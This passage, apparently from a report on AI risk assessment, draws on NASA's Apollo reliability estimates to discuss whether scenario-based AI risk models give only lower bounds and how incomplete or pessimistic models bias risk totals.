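Rejecting reliability figures also has risks. During Apollo, a NASA analysis put the chance of success below 5%. The agency's leader feared that such numbers would do irreparable harm, and NASA stopped producing them. The estimate was far too pessimistic, but abandoning the method left the Shuttle's designers without a tool that might have exposed some of the vehicle's weaknesses.

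### Are current estimates only lower bounds?

Participants in the workshop raised a more specific objection, that many current AI risk models may give only a lower bound on the risk. Each model covers a few scenarios, and the ones it leaves out can only add to the total. A lower bound can justify stopping a release but not approving one. Suppose a developer will not accept more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year. If nine modelled scenarios add up to 1 in 10,000, the missing ones could still take the total over the limit. But if the nine add up to 1 in 500, the developer already has a reason not to release the system.

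Jackson and colleagues accept that lower bounds may be good enough for choosing between safeguards. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage from cyberattacks but the same result for which of three safeguards would prevent the most damage. That shared result is more convincing if the models use different data and assumptions.

However, an incomplete model can also overestimate the risk. The cybercrime study described earlier assumed that attackers could use all of an AI system's dangerous abilities, which could make its estimates too high for a system with good safeguards. A total that omits some scenarios and uses pessimistic assumptions for others is neither a lower bound nor an upper bound. Assessors who want a lower bound have to choose deliberately low figures for every scenario they include. High figures give an upper bound only for the included scenarios, and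 the risk from the others is still unknown.
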